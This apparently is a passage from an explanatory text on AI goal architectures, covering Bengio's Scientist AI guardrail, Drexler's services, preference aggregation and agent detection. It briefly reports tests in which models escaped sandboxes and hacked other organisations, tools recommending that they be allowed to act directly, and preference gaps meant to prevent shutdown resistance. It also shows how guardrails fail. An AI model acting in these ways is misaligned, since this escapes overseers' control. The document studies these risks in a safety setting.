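Byrnes's steering system resembles LeCun's intrinsic cost, and his learned predictors resemble LeCun's critic. But the critic predicts a single future cost, whereas Byrnes's predictors make separate predictions about taste, pain and other matters. This difference matters when a drive changes.

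An experiment on rats by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) illustrates the difference. The rats learned that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they kept away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that make the body crave salt. The rats went to the lever at once, although salt had never tasted good to them. If they had stored only a low value for the lever, as an ACT-R model stores a utility, they would have needed new experience to raise it. In Byrnes's explanation, they had learned that the lever predicted salt, and the steering system supplied the new value. Changing one bodily state redirected the rats and left their skills intact, which is close to a controllable goal.

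Salt is a favourable case because the steering system can detect it directly. The steering system has no detector for honesty or for what a user intends, so for these it can only reward the learning system. The learning system may then attach the reward to another concept that happened to predict it, as the maze network did with the corner where its cheese used to be.

Byrnes offers the model as an account of how brain-like AI would probably work, not as a finished safe design. It is attractive for safety because designers would write the steering system themselves, and that system would be small enough to study. They would still need to find drives that reliably lead the learning system to care about the right things, which Byrnes considers an unsolved problem.

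### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose leaving preferences out of the intelligent part altogether. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to act on the world. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a classifier that only learns to match its data has no preferences. A dangerous agent needs all three properties, so their proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to have a great deal of intelligence, little ability to act and no goal-directedness.

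The 2025 design has a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to give the probability of an answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop it into a four-part design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Takes a statement and its context, and returns the probability that the statement is true |
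| Explainer | Suggests intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, for the Predictor to assess |
| Scaffold | Ordinary program code that asks the questions and decides what to do with the answers |
| Guardrail | Uses the Predictor to check whether an answer or action would cause harm |

If the system needs a goal, the goal belongs in the scaffold, where people can read it.

Training has two unusual features, the first of which is how it treats text. A language model learns to continue whatever people write, including lies and threats, whereas the Predictor would learn from a record of who wrote what. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a record that a company called its product safe is evidence that the company said so, but whether the product is safe is a separate question.

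The other feature is a rule called consequence-invariance, which forbids any training signal that depends on what the Predictor's answers cause. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, illustrates the danger with a player on Brazil's football team who wants to predict the World Cup accurately. The player could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes to prevent this by training the Predictor only on how well it accounts for a fixed set of data, so that it gains nothing by making the world easier to predict.

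Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. For example, a counter might move one step left or right each turn, with a published forecast affecting which way it goes. If left and right are otherwise alike, any push from the forecast at one position must have an equal and opposite push at the mirror-image position. A predictor steering the counter towards 3 would have to push it to the right from both 1 and −1, which breaks the rule. Steering towards 0 doesn't break it, because 0 is its own mirror image. The rule therefore excludes many hidden goals but not all. A perfectly honest Predictor satisfies it, but an imperfect one may not, so Bengio and colleagues impose it on the training process instead.

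### The guardrail and its errors

Before releasing an answer, the guardrail compares two estimates of the probability of a harmful event H:

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold)

Q is the Predictor's estimate, and logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). If Δ reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

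LawZero gives no figure for the risk of harm if the system stays silent. If that risk were 2%, Δ would be about 3.0, well over a threshold of, say, 1. But if the Predictor wrongly put the risk of releasing the answer at 4%, Δ would be only 0.7 and the user would get the answer. A guardrail can therefore fail in the same way as the robot's cost module, through a wrong prediction, even if the definition of harm and the threshold stay the same.

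Bengio and colleagues have an argument that dangerous errors of this kind are unlikely. They consider disasters that would take many wrong judgements, all in the same direction, and prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Among randomly initialised Predictors with about the same training error, R is the largest share that would be dangerous. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. R is expected to be tiny because few patterns of error would serve a harmful plan, and C is expected to be modest because training never rewards harm.

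The proof is sound if one accepts the bound on C, so the dispute is about the size of the two numbers, and nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues illustrate R with a chatbot that slowly harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each. If each error had an independent chance of one in a hundred, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^−20000. They point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence matters a great deal to the probability, because a trained network's errors often share a cause. A Predictor that had never learned to recognise slow manipulation might misjudge all of those turns, and the chance of that single gap could be closer to one in a hundred.

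Researchers could look for such Predictors by training many copies and attacking those with similar training error. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The guarantee also explicitly excludes deliberate misuse, attacks through specially written queries, interactions between several Predictors, and agents built on top of the Predictor. It does not fully rule out the possibility that the network contains beliefs or plans that never appear in the statements it assesses. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would have to either appear in the Explainer's statements or keep making errors that training penalises.

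### What LawZero has built so far

The 2026 paper is theoretical. It lists requirements for sorting text into facts and claims but gives no finished method, and it leaves experiments for later. LawZero's research page describes one set of experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could detect, often with perfect accuracy, when researchers had masked some of their internal activity or added noise to it. The result is relevant to whether a model could work out that it is in training, but the experiments did not test the Predictor.

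LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from donors. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. According to The Logic, LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

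Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the AI may find a way round it. A guardrail for the best current agents would therefore have to match them, which is demanding for a first product. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls Scientist AI an architectural bet, and *AI Safety* recommends using it as one layer among several partly independent controls. Since no one has yet published a test of a working Predictor, relying on it alone would be hard to justify.

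### Drexler's services

Drexler's proposal limits the jobs that AI systems do. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that maximises a utility function, and suggests looking at how people develop and use AI systems. His alternative is a large collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

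A company that wanted a better delivery network might use one service to propose layouts, another to simulate them and a third to look for faults. Managers would compare the results and choose a layout. Each service would have a narrow goal, and only the managers would hold the wider goal. Some services could develop other services, so research could speed up without any one system improving itself. Drexler allows for agents. In a passage quoted by the EA Forum, he calls them "a class of service-providing products", which people may or may not choose to build.

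The safety claim is that a service which stops when its job is done has little use for money, influence or its own survival, and people can withdraw it without shutting down everything else. One gap is that some customers want a service without a fixed end. They may want, for example, an agent that keeps making money with hardly any supervision.

One general model can now propose the layouts, simulate them and check them for faults, whereas many readers took the report to describe a separate model for each service. A supporter of the report can reply that a service is defined by its task and limits, whatever model it runs on. But if all three services share a model, they may share its blind spots, and the checking service may miss the design service's mistakes.

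No one has tested an economy of services as a whole. Many current products resemble one, in that a user sets a task and a budget and the work ends. The results for teams of agents showed that dividing up the work improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others. Giving a system a bounded task also does not ensure that its actions stay within bounds. Be Giant mentions controlled tests in which leading models escaped their sandboxes and hacked into other organisations.

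### Putting a predictor in a loop

A predictor with no goal can still supply the intelligence for a system that has one. A short program could query it for what an agent would do next to get a parcel to room 14, carry out the predicted action, add the result to the next query and repeat. The program and predictor together would be an agent, with its goal in the program's query. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2025 and noted that a user might create such an agent by accident.

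Supporters of these designs reply that people could at least find the goal, and that a guardrail could check each action before the program carried it out. Both are advantages over a model that has learned goals from reward, and a goal that is easy to find is probably also easy to change. But the system would still be unsafe if the written goal were harmful, or if many individually acceptable actions added up to a disaster.

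*Tools want to become agents* also argues that a tool that only produces plans may recommend that its owner let it act directly. A good plan makes full use of the owner's resources, and the tool itself is one of the most powerful. The tool does not need to want freedom to make this recommendation, because it is only answering the request for the best plan.

The argument applies most strongly to a system that searches for the best plan. A Predictor that only estimates whether a given plan would work doesn't choose among plans, so the scaffold has to. The scaffold's developers could exclude plans that give the AI more control, or have the guardrail reject them. They would then have to accept a plan that scores worse on the original measure, which a competitor might refuse to do.

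### Whether competition favours agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects competitors to choose agents over tool AIs, which only give information. He argues that tools will be less efficient and less valuable because people have to approve and carry out every action. If a tool proposed 1,000 actions an hour and a person took ten seconds to check each, checking an hour's proposals would take nearly three hours. He also thinks tools will be less intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and where to spend its computing time, and can get better at making those choices.

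One reply is that most of an AI system's intelligence may come from learning to predict a large, fixed body of data, which requires no agency. Developers could then add a fairly small agent to a powerful predictor, and the two would be complementary products. Another reply is that Gwern's examples do not require open-ended autonomy. A program that selects its own training examples makes some choices but does not need to act in the outside world. Trading programs act far too fast for people to approve each action, but their owners limit what they can do.

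The commercial part of Gwern's prediction has held up well. Developers now train language models on whole tasks and sell them as agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that this training also makes the models more driven, so developers cannot simply decide to keep them as tools. Gwern's claim about intelligence is harder to judge, because nobody has built a Scientist AI large enough to compare with the best agents.

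Bengio and colleagues accept that companies and countries are under pressure to build agents, which is partly why they propose the guardrail as well as the stand-alone predictor. A guardrail lets a company keep its agent and add a check. But if the guardrail must be as capable as the agent and assess every action, it could nearly double the computing bill, and a rival without one would have a cheaper and faster product. Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for legislation and international treaties, since a better design alone does not give every developer a reason to use it.

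## When the parts have goals of their own

LeCun, Byrnes and Bengio all try to design systems whose goals are in one known place. Other systems contain several parts with goals of their own, like the agencies in Minsky's society of mind. Such a system may have no goal as a whole, depending on how it combines the preferences of its parts.

### A vote that goes round in circles

Suppose the delivery robot has three options: take the short route (A), take the long route (B), or recharge first (C). The delivery module ranks these options by speed, the battery module by how much charge they leave, and the quiet module by how little they disturb people in the offices.

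| Module | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | A | B | C |
| Battery | C | A | B |
| Quiet | B | C | A |

The robot's program settles each pair by majority vote. A beats B because the delivery and battery modules rank it higher. B beats C because delivery and quiet rank it higher, and C beats A because battery and quiet do. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each module's ranking is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this paradox to Nicolas de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

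If the program holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Starting with A and B leads to C, for example, while starting with B and C leads to A. A programmer could therefore redirect the robot by reordering the votes, without changing any module's goal. If the program keeps holding votes on whether to replace the current plan, the robot might keep switching from A to C to B and back to A until its battery runs down.

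A better voting rule would not remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet five reasonable conditions at once. The conditions are that the method accepts any set of rankings, always produces a consistent ranking, ranks one option above another when every part does, compares two options using only the parts' rankings of those two, and doesn't let one part decide every result. A designer has to give up at least one of these. Brooks came close to giving up the last condition, because his wiring determined which layer prevailed.

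Amartya Sen, another economist, took Arrow's result to show that rankings contain too little information. The robot's table doesn't show whether the battery is slightly low or nearly empty. If the modules also report how much better one option is than another, the program can take those differences into account when it chooses.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups of people that also applies to the parts of a machine. The theorem has three assumptions.

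1. Each part gives every outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.
2. The whole system also ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function.
3. Whenever every part is indifferent between two gambles, the whole is indifferent too.

Under these assumptions, the utility function of the whole is a weighted sum of those of the parts:

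U = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ + constant

Here uᵢ is the utility function of part i and wᵢ its weight. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) restates the result in this form. The third assumption by itself allows negative weights. A stronger condition, that the whole must prefer one option to another if at least one part does and no part has the opposite preference, makes it possible to choose positive weights for every part.

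By the third assumption, the whole can't prefer one gamble to another if both give every part the same expected utility, so its expected utility can depend only on theirs. Expected utilities are averages, so mixing two gambles averages the whole's utility in the same proportions as the parts' utilities. Only a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, plus perhaps a constant, has this property.

Suppose the three modules assign the following utilities.

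| | A: short route | B: long route | C: recharge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Battery | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Quiet | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total with equal weights | 14 | **16** | 15 |
| Total with the delivery weight doubled | **24** | 22 | 15 |
| Total with the battery weight doubled | 18 | 16 | **25** |

The rankings are the same as before, but the cycle is gone. A programmer can now redirect the robot by changing a weight, without altering any module's skills. But utilities have no natural unit. If the programmer doubles every utility in the battery module, that module still ranks all gambles the same way but has twice the influence. Controlling the robot through the weights therefore requires a fixed scale for each module, such as the 0 to 10 range used here.

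If the robot scores each outcome by the utility of the worst-off module, it can choose a plan that every module ranks below another option. A designer might still prefer this rule to adding utilities, because the sum can sacrifice one module to the others. Suppose plan X gives two modules 10 and 0, plan Y gives them 0 and 10, and plan Z gives them 4 each. The robot picks Z, but both modules would prefer tossing a coin between X and Y, which gives each an expected utility of 5. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* makes the same argument about an AI that acts on behalf of all people, and concludes that any alternative to a weighted sum could lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.)

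The theorem also requires the parts to agree on probabilities, and modules with separate sources of information may not. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) recounts Philippe Mongin's 1995 result that if the parts differ in both their beliefs and their utilities, a whole that respects their unanimous preferences has to copy the preferences of one part. One reason is that parts can agree by mistake. Suppose the robot can either wait or follow the rule "short route if the fire door is open, otherwise long route". The delivery module puts the chance of an open door at 90%, and the quiet module puts it at 10%. Both prefer the rule to waiting because each expects it to select the route that module favours, but at least one of their estimates is badly wrong. A shared estimate of the door's state would remove the problem, so combining the modules' goals depends partly on combining their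 information.

Real systems will rarely meet Harsanyi's conditions exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a weighted sum is still approximately right when the unanimity condition almost holds. This result doesn't help with the voting robot, which has no consistent ranking. Harsanyi assumed that the whole maximises expected utility, so his theorem gives no reason to expect a given collection of parts to do so.

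### Committees with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a kind of system that avoids preference cycles without having a utility function. Its parts form a committee that changes course only if none of them objects.

Suppose the delivery and quiet modules can each veto a change of route. The robot then stays on whichever route it is already taking, because the delivery module vetoes a switch to the long route and the quiet module vetoes a switch to the short one. An indifferent robot would switch for any small benefit, such as the long route becoming a few metres shorter, but here the delivery module would still veto the change. The robot's preferences are incomplete, because it neither prefers one route to the other nor is indifferent between them. Unlike the voting robot, it can't be led through a cycle of switches by a series of offers.

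Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, if the number of options is finite. His main real-world example is a financial market. Traders accept only deals that leave them no worse off, and past trades determine who holds the wealth, so the market's behaviour depends on its history. He also suspects that a committee describes people better than a single utility function does.

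The result shows that one can describe a system's behaviour as that of a committee, which is a much weaker claim than that the system contains one. But if a program does work as a committee, it has no weights to adjust. Its choice depends on which parts have vetoes and on where it starts. Changing the default route from short to long would change where the robot goes, even if every module kept the same goal.

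Vetoes are also connected to Harsanyi's theorem. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends the theorem to preferences with gaps, which are represented by a set of utility functions instead of one. Each function in the whole's set is then a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, and the whole prefers an option only if every function favours it.

### Agreements that close the gaps

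Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that parts with vetoes can do better by agreeing to give up some of those vetoes, and that such agreements turn the committee into a single utility maximiser.

In the post's example, John and David share a pizza and are offered three swaps, each for a pizza with a different topping. Either can veto a swap. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If both gave up these vetoes, they would end up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. To keep the deal fair, they can draw random numbers at the start to decide who gives up a veto, with the odds set so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before.

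The post doesn't give the odds. If the two start with cheese and every offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, John should always give up his veto and David should give up his with probability 7/9.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Chance of ending with it under vetoes | Chance after the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
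| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The agreement moves 4.8 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the parts can keep finding improvements like this until the remaining preferences fit one utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in the argument. John and David need the same beliefs about which offers are likely. Oddly, they also look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they consider each swap. In a more complicated case, the bargaining could break down. Parts of a program may also have no way to make a binding agreement. ACT-R's modules, for instance, cannot negotiate. But Wentworth and Lorell point out that a designer or training could make the same change to the system beforehand.

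The dispute matters for safety because Elliott Thornley had proposed using gaps in an AI's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown. If the agreement argument is right, such gaps may not last. A designer who gives one module a veto over dangerous actions would then have to check that training or bargaining could not remove the veto. So far the argument is purely theoretical, and it gives little evidence of how often trained systems would close their gaps.

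### Where one agent ends and another begins

So far the robot's modules have been labelled in advance, but in a trained network or a large collection of programs, someone first has to work out which parts are agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test: a system is an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe fails the test because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

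Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. It also changes direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side.

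A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means. The experimenters make the chance of finding cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

The result can depend on whether the test includes the process that made the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. The same applies to most networks trained by reinforcement learning, which adapt only if someone retrains them.

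A system called an actor-critic shows how a pair of parts can pursue something that neither has as its own goal. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, whether or not it is right. The critic's utility is

−(R − Y)²

where R is the actual reward and Y is its prediction, so it gains only from accuracy. Together, however, they seek reward. Kenton and colleagues' test finds two agents when it includes the critic's predictions as a variable, and one reward-seeking agent when it leaves them out. Both descriptions are correct. But an analyst who treated the actor as a mere mechanism could wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence its reward.

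The method can also merge agents that a person would count separately. When a human and a robot have the same utility, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a flaw to be fixed. By the same logic, the delivery robot's three modules would count as one agent if they all maximised the same weighted sum, and as three if each maximised its own utility, even if the wiring were the same in both cases.

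### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The causal test gives a yes or no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well a proposed goal predicts what a system does, which is close to the idea of a behavioural goal. For each goal, they construct models of agents that pursue it with different degrees of success but otherwise act as randomly as possible. The score is the best model's accuracy minus that of random guessing:

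score = E[ln p(action)] − ln(1/n)

Here p(action) is the probability the model gives to the action taken, n is the number of available actions, and E is an average over the system's behaviour. If a mouse with two choices goes towards cheese 80% of the time, the best model scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also has a goal-directedness of 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

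Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square per side to as many as four. The agent's score for the goal of reaching the area fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent kept heading for the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its moves better.

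The measure depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers consider. Almost any consistent behaviour looks perfectly goal-directed if the proposed goal is to behave in exactly that way. Suppose the voting robot always compares A with B first, and so always recharges before setting off. It would score highly for a goal of recharging first, even though only one module ranks recharging highest and the result depends on the order of the votes. If someone changed the order, that goal would no longer predict the robot's behaviour.

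### What behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that this kind of failure is partly unavoidable. They assume that an AI maximises a known utility using an internal model of the world, and ask what observers can predict about its decisions in a new situation.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observers know exactly how each has worked so far. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data but favour opposite treatments for these patients, and the observers don't know which model the AI has learned. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's estimate of the second treatment's advantage over the first could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the data narrow the range but don't rule out either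 choice.

That calculation still assumes that the observers know the AI's goal. Suppose the AI has learned a substitute for the official measure of health, and the substitute indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure does. The guaranteed range then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. The range covers the whole scale if nobody knows how the two measures are related, or if the AI learns that something has changed but the observers don't know how it interprets the change.

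Bellot and colleagues find that observations from more environments narrow the range, and so does some knowledge of the causal structure the AI relies on. This is a reason to examine a system's parts as well as its behaviour. The results apply to a group only if the group as a whole maximises expected utility, which the voting robot does not, so groups may be even harder to predict. Arghal and colleagues note a related criticism by Rajcic and Søgaard, who argue that behavioural measures of goal-directedness fail when several agents interact.

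### Groups of AI agents

Tests of a single agent can miss a tendency that appears only in a group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents and had each choose a name from a list. The two agents received a reward if they chose the same name and a penalty if they did not. Each agent's prompt covered only its own recent rounds and did not mention a wider group. Groups of 24 to 200 agents still settled on shared names.

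Some names won more often than others, even when agents tested individually had shown no preference for them. A minority that always used a different name could also get the rest to switch to it. The game rewarded only agreement, so the agents had no reason to resist a popular name. Groups with conflicting goals might behave differently. But the results show that a developer could test one copy of a model, find no bias, and still deploy a biased group.

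A goal can also spread. The Valentine's Day party in Smallville began as an intention in Isabella's memory, and five other characters turned up. Park and colleagues did not test this, but deleting the intention from her memory after she had sent out the invitations might not have stopped the others from coming, because their own memories included the party too.

Agents that developers meant to keep apart might also find a way to communicate. Correcting one agent's instructions might then have little effect, because the others could continue with the old goal or pass it back to that agent. An engineer who wants to redirect the group has to change the goal everywhere the agents store it, including in any messages they can still read, and then watch what the whole group does.
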